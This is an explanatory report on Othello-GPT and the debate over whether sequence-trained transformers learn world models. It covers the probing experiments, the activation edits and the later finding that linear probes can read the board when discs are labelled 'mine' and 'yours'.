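# Othello-GPT and the dispute over world models in sequence predictors

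## What is Othello-GPT, and what dispute was it meant to test?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that researchers at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University trained in 2022 to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network received only the names of squares in the order players had placed discs on them, without the rules or the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reported that the network almost always proposed legal moves, and that its internal activity contained a usable record of the position on the board. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the Othello studies as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form models of the world.

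The dispute behind the experiment is over whether a system that only predicts tokens can learn anything about the process that produced them, such as a person describing a room or two people playing a game. Tokens are the units a language model divides text into. They are usually words or parts of words, but in Othello-GPT they are moves. The model learns by guessing each next token and adjusting its parameters based on the correct answer.

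The world-model view is that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn a model of the process that produced them. A world model here is an internal representation that the network uses for its predictions and from which the state of that process can be recovered. The surface-statistics view, prominent from 2020 to 2022, is that good predictions come from memorised correlations among tokens and that nothing inside the network corresponds to the process.

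### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020) made the sceptics' theoretical case in *Climbing towards NLU*, arguing that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They defined form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Training text contains expressions but not intents, so on this account more text does not help.

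Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict B's replies very well, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with a phrase B used after similar messages. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help her.

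A less famous example in the same paper is closer to Othello. Suppose someone trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller thought this request patently unfair, because the form of the code does not include information on how to execute it. They allowed an exception for unit tests in the code, which pair inputs with expected outputs and would give partial grounding to a learner equipped to recognise them. Game transcripts are arguably close to this exception. No token describes the board, but whether a move is legal depends on the position that earlier moves produced, so the transcripts contain indirect evidence about that position.

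The suspicion also had experimental support. Bender and Koller cited a 2019 study by Niven and Kao of BERT, a Google language model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added negated examples, which made the words hinting at the right answer appear equally often with wrong ones. Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the view its most quoted form in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They wrote that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate, any picture of what the reader is thinking or "any model of the world", and that it is "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine.

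That sentence combines separate claims. A network might keep track of the situation a text describes without having access to anyone's intentions. Othello-GPT bears on whether a network can track a situation and hardly at all on whether it has access to intentions, so even a complete success would leave much of Bender and Koller's argument about meaning unaffected.

### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) presented *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. (This is Belinda Li; Kenneth Li led the Othello work.) They took BART and T5, two language models pretrained on ordinary text, and trained them further on descriptions of simple situations. In the Alchemy data, a passage lists the contents of several beakers, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. In TextWorld, a generator of text games, a player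 moves among doors, chests and keys. Such texts leave consequences unstated. For example, if a player picks up a key that was the only item in a chest, the chest is now empty, but no sentence states this.

The team then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's internal numbers. For T5, the probe recovered the complete final situation in 14.3% of Alchemy passages and 53.8% of TextWorld passages. Guessing that nothing had changed since the start would have been right in 0% and 9.7%. Accuracy was higher when counted entity by entity, but in Alchemy the probe's lead over the no-change guess was smaller, with 75.5% of beakers right compared with 62.7%.

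They also changed the internal numbers directly. T5 and BART encode a passage before they continue it, and the encoding of a beaker's opening description reflects what later happens to it. The experimenters took a passage in which somebody drains the first beaker, and replaced its encoding of the second beaker with the second beaker's encoding from a passage in which somebody drains that one instead. The mixture corresponds to two empty beakers, and no actual text had produced it. T5's next instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, against 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed encodings.

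This is evidence against the strong version of the surface-statistics reading, but the recovered states were often wrong and the situations were extremely simple, as the paper stressed. Most of the probe's success also depended on pretraining on general text, and nobody can say exactly what in that text taught the models about containers and liquids. A cleaner test needed a world whose state is always known and a network whose entire training data the experimenters controlled. Toshniwal and colleagues had taken a step toward such a test in 2021 with chess transcripts, though they examined the model's moves and not its internal representations.

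### The game

Othello is a two-player game, simpler than chess, played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require every move to outflank at least one opposing disc. A move outflanks discs when it encloses an unbroken straight row of them, horizontally, vertically or diagonally, between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips all the enclosed discs. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. The player with more discs showing their colour wins.

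Li, Hopkins and colleagues used a starting position with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5. (The federation's diagram is the mirror image, which changes only the names of the squares.) Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White's one remaining disc is on E4, and White can play C4, C6 or E6, each of which encloses one black disc between the new white disc and the one on E4.

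If White plays C6, the disc on D5 turns white again. If Black then plays D6, the disc turns black once more. The transcript now reads C5, C6, D6. D5 does not appear in it, yet the disc there has changed colour three times. It is easy to tell from a transcript whether a square is occupied, by checking whether anyone has played there. Colour is harder to work out because it depends on the order of moves elsewhere.

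A network also cannot rely on storing games, because there are too many. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, estimates that there are about 10^58 possible games and 10^28 positions, assuming about ten legal moves per position and 58 moves per game.

### The network

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind the GPT language models. It has 8 layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), 25.3 million parameters. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) kept the same number of layers and the same dimensions in its study of networks trained on several versions of Othello.

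Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The four centre squares have none, because discs occupy them from the start. The network receives each token only as an index number, such as 4 for A4 and 58 for H6. The input does not specify that C4 and C5 are neighbours, or that a board exists. Forfeited turns have no token, so a move's position in the list does not always show which player made it.

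The computation runs as follows. Each move in the transcript starts as a vector of 512 numbers, random before training. The vectors then pass through the eight layers. In each layer, an attention step first brings in information from earlier moves; eight attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights for which moves count and what to copy from them. A small feedforward network, usually called an MLP, then processes each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received:

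x after layer l = x before layer l + what layer l contributes

This running total is called the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed after training. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the latest move into 60 scores, one per square, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

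Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for each move is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move actually played. When each move is chosen uniformly at random from k legal moves, the lowest achievable average loss is ln k. The network reaches it only by giving each legal move a probability of 1/k and every other move zero. After Black's C5, for example, C4, C6 and E6 should each get one third. Predicting random games as well as possible therefore requires identifying exactly which moves are legal, and knowledge of strategy doesn't improve the predictions.

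A probe for this network takes the 512 activations at some layer and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe computes three weighted sums, one per answer, and picks the answer with the largest. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, which makes it more powerful but harder to interpret, because the probe itself might be working out part of the board state. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations partway through a computation, let the later layers run, and check whether the predicted moves change as expected.

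### Two training sets and a missing opening

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on two collections of games. The championship set came from two online archives of human tournament play, with 7,605 and 132,921 games, and 80% of these games were used for training. The synthetic set had 20 million training games, nearly 180 times as many, with moves picked at random from the legal ones rather than chosen by experts trying to win.

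The researchers took games held back from training and checked after every move whether the network's most probable next move was legal.

| Version of the network | Training games | Top prediction illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 93.29% |
| Championship | about 112,000 | 5.17% |
| Synthetic | 20 million | 0.01% |
| Synthetic, no game opening with C5 | 20 million | 0.02% |

The gap in error rate between the championship and synthetic models is more likely due to the difference in the number of training games than to the network being too small to learn both rules and strategy. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a LessWrong post of early 2023, gave the second explanation, but its author later withdrew it. The comparison cannot settle the point because the two sets of games differ in both size and style of play. Which model an experiment used matters later in this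 report, because a network with a 5% error rate and one with a 0.01% error rate may well have learned different things.

The 0.01% figure is also somewhat generous because it counts only the top choice, and a network can rank a legal move first while giving some probability to illegal ones. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that a synthetic model assigns to all illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. The total stays low for most of a game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. So the network follows the rules very well, but it doesn't reach the zero probability for illegal moves that the training objective rewards.

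The last row of the table is a test for memorisation. Othello's four possible opening moves are symmetric, so each begins a quarter of all possible games. The researchers trained the network on a new set of 20 million random games, none of which began with C5. Its error rate on test games rose only to 0.02%. If the test games covered all four openings, as the LessWrong post assumes, the error rate on C5 games would be only about 0.08% even if every error occurred in those games.

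This rules out the crudest explanation, that the network stores transcripts and looks up the next move. That was already implausible because there are more ways to play the first dozen or so moves than there are games in the training set, so a held-out game soon reaches a sequence the network has not seen. A game that starts with the opening excluded from training does so at the first move.

The test does not rule out subtler statistics. A network could learn many partial regularities, such as which squares tend to become playable after certain nearby moves, and apply them in games with any opening. Another limitation is transpositions, different move orders that end in the same position. The sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce identical boards, and the second was still in the training data. Li and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that they wanted to prevent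 memorisation of the input, which consists of moves, not boards. This reply is reasonable, though limited. A network that exploited the overlap would already be treating the two sequences as leading to the same position, which one would hardly expect if it only stored transcripts.

### Where the readings disagree

Both sides can accept that Othello-GPT plays legally, but they disagree on five questions about what produces the legal moves. Some of the expectations below were recorded at the time, and the rest are inferred from what each view implies.

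Kenneth Li set out the first two in a parable in his 2023 article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many visits it starts calling legal moves itself. One day the friends find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their current game. They rearrange the seeds while the crow is distracted, and its next call is legal only in the new arrangement. Like the octopus, the crow has access only to form. Li drew a limited moral from the parable and declined to say whether the crow understands anything.

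One test is whether the state of the board can be decoded from the network's activations. If the network has a world model, decoding should be possible, and much more accurate from a trained network than from an untrained one. Li and colleagues stated this expectation when they designed their probes. The opposite prediction is a reconstruction, since Bender and Koller never predicted that a probe would fail on a board game, and they granted that neural representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as similarity between words. The LessWrong post also raised the awkward possibility that the set of legal moves often reveals much of the board, so any network that can work out which moves are legal will contain information from which a probe could partly rebuild the position.

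Rearranging the seeds corresponds to testing whether the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues' criterion was to edit the activations until the board decoded by the probe differs in one square. If the predicted moves then match the legal moves on the edited board and no longer those on the original, the representation has a causal role. A natural reconstruction of their reasoning is that a mere list of correlations would not respond in this orderly way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats legal prediction, decoding and editing as three separate levels of evidence, with Othello-GPT as the best-known case that reaches all three.

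One possible test is whether a network treats two routes to the same board alike. The sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both lead to the same board, with White to move and C4 and E6 as the only legal moves. In his essay, Kenneth Li called the board a "sufficient statistic" for the next move, meaning that the order of the earlier moves adds nothing once the position is known. For the random games, this is exactly true if one also knows whose turn it is. A network that works from the board should therefore make the same predictions on both routes, while one that works from sequences could easily make different ones. Neither side proposed this test in 2022, so both expectations are reconstructions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later formalized the test, using measures based on a classical theorem about when two sequences count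 as equivalent.

Li and colleagues only partly stated the question of *transfer*, which is whether what a network learns carries over to situations unlike its training data. Their introduction raises the worry that spurious correlations break down on unfamiliar data, and this was the main practical reason they gave for caring about the dispute. They also planned to test a modest form of transfer, using interventions that set up boards no legal game can reach. The stronger expectation, that a network with a real model of the board could use it under changed rules or for a new task, is again a reconstruction.

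Researchers disagreed from the start, at least in general terms, about whether large language models also form world models. Bender and Koller held that there is an obstacle in principle, which scale does not remove. Li and colleagues hoped that their tools would be useful for natural language, and suggested looking next at language models whose training text happened to include game transcripts. Kenneth Li was cautious about moving to larger models. With Othello, the researcher knows the whole state in advance and can check every square, but for a model trained on human text, he wrote, we know at best a small fraction of the world model we would be looking for.

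## Does the network hold the board in its activations, and does it use it?

To test whether Othello-GPT's activations represent the board, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares at each of the eight layers. A program that replays the moves supplied the correct answers. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the examples and measured errors on the other 20%. They kept the network's weights fixed, so training the probes could not add information about the board to the network.

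### Reading the board

The linear probe computes

p(x) = softmax(W x)

where x is the vector of activations at the latest move and W is the table of weights that produces the three scores, for empty, black and white. The nonlinear probe adds its hidden layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

W₂ produces one weighted sum per hidden unit, ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, and W₁ turns the results into three scores. ReLU lets a hidden unit stay at zero until several activations are high together, which a plain weighted sum cannot do.

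A probe that ignored the activations and always answered "empty" would be right on 52.95% of squares and wrong on 47%. (Li and colleagues list 52.95% among their error rates, but their footnote about the 47% implies that it is an accuracy.) Occupied squares are easy to identify from a transcript, so a harder baseline assumes they are known and guesses each one's colour at random. It would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares.

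The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong, by layer.

| Layer | Linear, random network | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, random network | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
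| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did poorly, with error rates that never fell below 20%. Even on the synthetic model, training the network lowered the error rate by only five to seven percentage points. The probes identified colour little better than a coin toss would.

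On a random network, the nonlinear probes did hardly better than the linear ones, but on the synthetic model their error rate fell to 1.7% at layer 7, or about one wrong square per board. On the championship model, their lowest error rate was 9.4%, or about six squares. Chance variation in the probes' training cannot explain these gaps, because the standard deviation over 100 repetitions was at most 0.1 percentage points.

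Probes of moderate size were also most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for very long. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network takes a little while to register a change and later begins to lose information about old ones.

### Could the probe be working out the board?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell writes that she was unimpressed when she first read these results, because the probe itself might be working out the board. Li and colleagues trained the probes directly on board states, which the network never saw. If the activations were only a compressed copy of the move list, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could unpack the list, work out the consequences of each move and give the right answer for D5, even though the network had never worked out the colour of any disc.

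Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three members of the original team, later made much the same point in general terms in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They wrote that success with a very complex probe is mainly evidence about the data, because it shows that the input contained enough information to reconstruct the board and that the network did not destroy it. They proposed calling a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could read it directly from the input. Where input and activations are hard to compare directly, they suggested using a random network as a control.

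As a control, the 2022 paper also tested its nonlinear probe on an untrained network, whose activations still carry information about the moves in scrambled form. If the probe could replay a game from any encoding of the moves, it should have succeeded there, but it got about a quarter of the squares wrong. So training had made the board much easier to read from the activations.

This answers only the simplest form of the objection. Random layers may scramble the moves, while a trained network might store them in an orderly way. That would make it easier for the probe to work out the board from the moves, even if the network didn't represent the board itself.

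Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested this more directly by giving probes the raw move list. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. They measured the share of errors a probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common content, so 0 means no improvement over guessing and 1 means no errors. A nonlinear probe scored 0.58 on a random network, 0.81 on the raw moves and 0.98 on a trained network. The random network was therefore too easy a comparison, but the probe still made about eight times as many errors with the raw moves as with the trained network's activations.

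A much larger probe could presumably learn to replay the game, so this result applies to probes of modest size. It also doesn't show whether the network uses the board. Brodjian and colleagues trained another network on a version of Othello without flipping, in which every game fills the same checkerboard and a disc's colour depends only on its square. Probes read that board perfectly, even from a random network. But when the researchers changed a disc's colour in the trained network's activations, the predicted moves did not change accordingly.

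In ordinary Othello, too, a probe can read most of the board from a network that does not seem to use it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained single-layer versions of Othello-GPT that still chose legal moves about 95% of the time or more. A probe could read roughly nine squares in ten from their activations, but editing the board there did not steer their moves.

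### Editing a square

To test whether the eight-layer network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed how its activations represented one square. They ran the network on a partial game, stopped at a chosen layer, and used the probe to decode a board B from the activations. They then specified a target board B′ that differed from B in one square, and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe decoded B′.

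The adjustment uses gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network. The loss L is the cross-entropy between the probe's probabilities and the edited board, and each step is

x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. In ordinary probe training, the activations stay fixed and the probe's weights change to reduce the loss. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. The loss refers only to the contents of squares, so the procedure never receives any information about which moves should become legal.

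A single edit may not last, because attention at the next layer brings in information from earlier moves, whose unedited activations still reflect the original game. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 and found it back in its original colour one layer later. They therefore repeated the edit after each layer, using that layer's probe, through to the end of the network. By the later layers, the edit to C4 held.

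The best results came from starting at layer 4 and editing five layers in all. (An appendix gives layer 5 as the best start, with slightly more errors.) Edits that began much earlier changed layers where the network had not yet reliably computed the board state. Edits confined to the last layers changed the probe's answer, but the network went on predicting moves for the old board. Li and colleagues suggested that too little computation remained for the network to adapt.

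All 64 squares share the same 512 numbers, so editing one square could disturb others. Penalizing changes to the other squares did not clearly help.

### Counting errors after C5

The C5 opening shows how the researchers scored these edits. After Black's C5 there are black discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5 and a white disc on E4, and White can play C4, C6 or E6. Now suppose an experimenter turns D5 back to white in the activations, leaving everything else as it was. On the edited board, White has five legal moves:

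- B5, which encloses C5
- C4, which encloses D4
- D3, which also encloses D4, this time from above
- E6, which encloses E5
- F5, which also encloses E5, from the side

C6 is no longer legal because the disc it would have flipped is now white. No legal game can produce this board, since every opening move flips one disc and leaves four black discs and one white, while the edited board has three black and two white.

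The edited board has five legal moves, so the experimenter compares them with the network's five most probable predictions. Each illegal move among the predictions counts as an error, as does each legal move missing from them, so a completely successful edit scores zero.

If the edit had no effect, C4, C6 and E6 would still head the list, followed by two squares to which the network assigns almost no probability. If neither of these is B5, D3 or F5, the list would contain three wrong moves and omit three right ones, for a total of six errors. Errors always come in pairs because the two lists are the same length, so each wrong move takes the place of a right one.

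Checking only the network's top-ranked move would be far less informative. C4 and E6 are legal on both boards, so a network unaffected by the edit could still pass.

### Two thousand edits

Li and colleagues put together 1,000 "natural" cases, in which legal play could reach the edited board, and 1,000 "unnatural" ones, in which it could not. Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient gives a board with two disconnected blocks of discs as an example of an unnatural case. For comparison, the team scored the network's original predictions against the edited boards, as if the edit had done nothing.

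| Edited boards | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 errors per case means at most about 60 of the 1,000 natural cases contained any error. For the unreachable boards, the limit is about 30.

The results on unreachable boards are stronger evidence against the surface-statistics reading than those on reachable boards. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network could not have learned from its training data which moves follow it. With a reachable board, the edit might only have shifted the activations towards those for another game, and the network might then have predicted the moves that usually follow that game.

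Brodjian and colleagues repeated the gradient edit on a newly trained network, changing one disc after 20 moves. They measured the predicted probabilities on the squares whose legality the edit should change, using an index that runs from −1 for a match with the original board to +1 for a match with the edited board. The index rose from −0.93 to +0.83, and the results were nearly the same for reachable and unreachable boards. But the edit removed only 72% of the error in the full prediction. Li and colleagues' scores depended only on which moves ranked highest, which probably made the edits look somewhat more accurate than they were.

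The method is still open to doubt because it changes activations right up to the last layer and could perhaps force the output directly. The probe might also infer the board from a list of legal moves already in the activations, a possibility the LessWrong post raised. In that case, editing "the board" would really mean editing that list.

Edits near the output work worst, whereas they should work best if either suspicion were right. Li and colleagues found this in 2022, and Hazineh and colleagues found that editing either of the last two layers had essentially no effect, although their probe decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy. In their replication, Brodjian and colleagues found that gradient edits worked only if they began before layer 6, and that a simpler edit, made once at a single middle layer, worked about as well as the repeated gradient edit. One would expect this pattern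 if the network computes the board by the middle layers and then uses it to find the legal moves.

The network might also keep a second copy of the board that the probes missed. *Emergent World Representations* did not examine this, but *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed from layer 5 the parts of the activations that a linear probe used for each square, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the accuracy of guessing at random among three answers. That is worse than always answering "empty", so the figure may partly reflect how the new probe was trained. The test found no sign of a second copy that a linear probe could read, but it could not rule out a nonlinear one.

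### Latent saliency maps

The same edits can show which discs a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues chose a predicted move and recorded its probability, p₀. They then flipped one disc in the activations, recorded the new probability p_s, and gave that disc's square the score

S_s = p₀ − p_s

The researchers repeated this for every disc, coloured the board by score, and called the result a latent saliency map. For example, after Black plays C5, a perfect predictor gives C6 a probability of one third. Flipping the disc on D5 makes C6 illegal, so the probability of C6 falls to zero and D5 scores one third.

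For the synthetic model, the high scores fall almost entirely on the discs that make the move legal, namely the opponent's discs in the row and the player's own disc at its far end. The championship model's maps highlight these discs and many others. Li and colleagues attributed the difference to the training data, since predicting an expert's move requires considering the whole position.

This is plausible, but the championship model's probes were also wrong on about six squares per board, compared with one or two for the synthetic model in the better layers. Less accurate probes probably make edits less precise, so some of the extra colour on its maps may be noise.

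Even for the synthetic model, a disc's low score on the maps doesn't mean that the network doesn't use that disc. If a move encloses two discs in a row, flipping the one farther from the new disc leaves the nearer one enclosed, so the move stays legal and the farther disc scores low. If a move encloses discs in two directions, flipping a disc in one direction leaves the move legal because it still encloses discs in the other.

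### How much of the prediction the board explains

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg distinguish a causal world model, which influences part of a network's output in a predictable way, from a causally complete one, which determines the output entirely. The 2022 edits are good evidence for a causal model of the board in the synthetic network. Changing one square in the network's activations changes the moves it predicts as the rules of Othello require, even on boards that cannot occur in a legal game. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing inside the network corresponds to the game.

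Each edit changed a single square, and the score measured only which moves the network ranked highest, so the edits do not show that the board representation fully determines the network's predictions. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits had the most influence early in the game. They suggested that the network may instead rely on surface statistics late in the game, when few continuations remain, but they did not test this.

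The edits also don't show how the later layers compute the legal moves from the board. A general procedure for finding enclosed rows would pass the test with D5, but so would a large collection of narrow rules, such as one that makes B5 playable whenever C5 is black, D5 is white and White is to move.

Unlike the rearranged birdseed in Kenneth Li's crow analogy, an edit to the network's activations doesn't stay in place. Brodjian and colleagues point out that a transformer goes back to the original sequence at the next step, so the edit changes one prediction and then largely disappears unless the experimenter also rewrites the history. The experiments therefore show that Othello-GPT represents the current position, but not that it could carry an altered position forward through several moves.

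Some readers drew much broader conclusions. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the work in 2023 to support the view that large language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts part of this, arguing that the interventions show the network acquired a representation in training that plays a role in prediction. But it distinguishes using such a representation from being able to acquire a new one when circumstances change, and the Othello edits tested only whether the network uses the one it has.

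Because their linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues wrote that the representation seemed to be nonlinear "in an essential way". But within a year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, read the board with linear probes by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours". This result persuaded Mitchell to reconsider her objection.

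## Why did simple probes fail at first and then succeed?

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same synthetic Othello-GPT and the same kind of linear probe, and changed only the labels. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The new probes classified it as empty, "mine" (a disc of the player about to move) or "yours" (a disc of the opponent). Linear probes never got more than 80% of squares right with the old labels, but with the new ones they were already accurate by layer 4 and peaked at 99.6%, slightly better than the nonlinear probes of 2022.

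### Mine and yours

When the turn passes, a disc can keep its colour but switch between "mine" and "yours", or change colour but keep its label. After Black opens with C5, White is to move, so the four black discs are "yours" and the white disc on E4 is "mine". White replies with C6, which turns D5 white, and now Black is to move. The disc on C5 is still black but has changed from "yours" to "mine", while the disc on D5 has changed from black to white but is still "yours".

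Nanda came across this coding while looking at individual neurons. Some were active on every other move, on odd-numbered moves in some games and even-numbered moves in others. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on one particular square together with a black disc on another. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same two squares with the colours swapped. He then trained one probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions and worked fairly well on the other's once he swapped black and white in its answers. The two probes had learned almost exactly opposite directions.

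Some algebra shows why a single colour probe had no chance. Let c be the colour of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white. Let t be the player to move, +1 for Black and −1 for White, and let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Then

c = m × t

A disc is "mine" if it is black with Black to move or white with White to move. Suppose the network stores m (whether the disc is mine) and t (whose turn it is), each along its own direction. A linear probe can then only compute a weighted sum a·m + b·t + k, where a, b and k are learned.

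| m | t | Colour | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | black | a + b + k |
| −1 | −1 | black | −a − b + k |
| +1 | −1 | white | a − b + k |
| −1 | +1 | white | −a + b + k |

To separate the colours, the sum would have to be positive in both black rows and negative in both white ones. This is impossible because each pair of rows adds up to 2k, which cannot be both positive and negative. A weighted sum could still get three of the four rows right, but training does not produce those weights. When the four cases are about equally common, the cross-entropy loss is lowest with a and b at zero, and the probe gives both colours the same probability.

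If the network had stored the product c along a separate direction, as well as storing m and t, the colour probes would have worked, so their failure is evidence that it didn't.

This suggests a figure for how badly a linear colour probe should do. Empty squares pose no difficulty, because whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, as Li and colleagues noted themselves. A game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so on average discs fill about 53% of the squares and the other 47% are empty. A probe that identifies all the empty squares and guesses the colour of every disc would get

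47% + ½ × 53% = 73.5%

of squares right. This is a calculation, and Nanda and colleagues do not report it as a finding. The linear probes of 2022 were right on 77% to 80% of squares, depending on the layer, and later reruns came out at about 75%.

The few points above the guessing rate probably come from knowing who placed each disc, since a disc still shows its original colour more often than not. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested this with a description of each game that recorded whether, when and by which player each square had been played, without working out any flips. A linear classifier using only this description got 76% of squares right in the black/white coding. A linear probe on the network's activations got 74.5%, and combining the activations with the description gave no improvement. So the linear colour probes of 2022 had found only what one could get from a list of who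 played where.

With the mine/yours labels, by contrast, a probe gets 80% of squares right from the flip-free description and 98.6% from the activations. Adding the activations to the description raises accuracy by 18 percentage points. This gain comes from the part of the board that depends on flips, which is the hard part of Othello.

### Could a linear probe be working out the board?

The main doubt about the 2022 nonlinear probes was that they might compute the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. A linear probe has very little capacity to do this. Each of its outputs is one weighted sum of 512 activations, but whether an early disc has flipped depends on a chain of later moves, and the effect of each move depends on the ones before it. If a weighted sum is right for nearly every square, the network must already have done almost all of the computation.

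The choice of labels leaves most of the jump from 74.5% to 98.6% unexplained, since in Garg's figures the flip-free description does only four points better on mine and yours than on black and white. Assigning the new labels requires knowing whose turn it is, but the probe does not receive the turn as an input, so it has to get that information from the activations too.

Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned to extract the player to move and the mine/yours label, and to combine the two into a colour. If so, the sceptics were still right that the probes computed something the network had not, but this was only one multiplication per square, far less than replaying the game would require.

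Linear probes can also recover whose turn it is. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of the network on 5 million random games and found that a linear probe could identify the player to move more than 99% of the time. This is slightly harder than counting moves, because players sometimes forfeit turns.

### Steering with one vector

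If the network stores the content of a square along a direction, there should be a much simpler way to edit the board than the gradient descent of 2022. Nanda and colleagues took the direction v that their probe had learned for, say, "D5 is mine" and added a multiple of it to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. The gradient method computes a new change for every position, but here the direction for a given square, content and layer is the same in every game.

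They tested the method on 1,000 positions, using the error count from the 2022 experiments. They also tried erasing a disc to leave its square empty, an edit that Li and colleagues had not attempted.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient method | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flipping, the crude method works about as well as the elaborate one. This matters because the crude method leaves the experimenter far less room to force an output by accident. Gradient descent can find odd combinations of activations that satisfy a probe but that the network would never produce. The crude method uses a fixed direction learned from ordinary games without any reference to legal moves, so the direction can hardly be tailored to the answer.

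Erasing is the more surprising success, because a played square never becomes empty again in a real game. The edited board therefore contradicts the moves the network has just processed, yet the network predicts moves for the edited board almost without error.

The predictions changed only when Nanda and colleagues added the vector at enough layers. They thought later layers might still use unedited information from earlier ones, or the network might partly undo the edit. In Nanda's first trials, which edited a single layer, the probability of newly legal moves rose sharply but often stayed below that of moves that had been legal all along.

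Baldwin got cleaner results from single-layer edits after tuning their strength, and then tried replacing the whole board instead of changing one square. Baldwin took a board from a different game, used the probe's weights in reverse to calculate 512 activations that would represent it, and overwrote the network's activations at the latest move with these. This erases anything at that point in the residual stream that the board probe does not capture. Even so, in one example, with the new board inserted after layer 4, the network's predictions clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Across roughly 28,000 such replacements, those made after layers 4 and 5 worked best. The later layers can evidently do most of the work of predicting legal moves with little more than the board, although attention still gives them access to the earlier moves of the original game.

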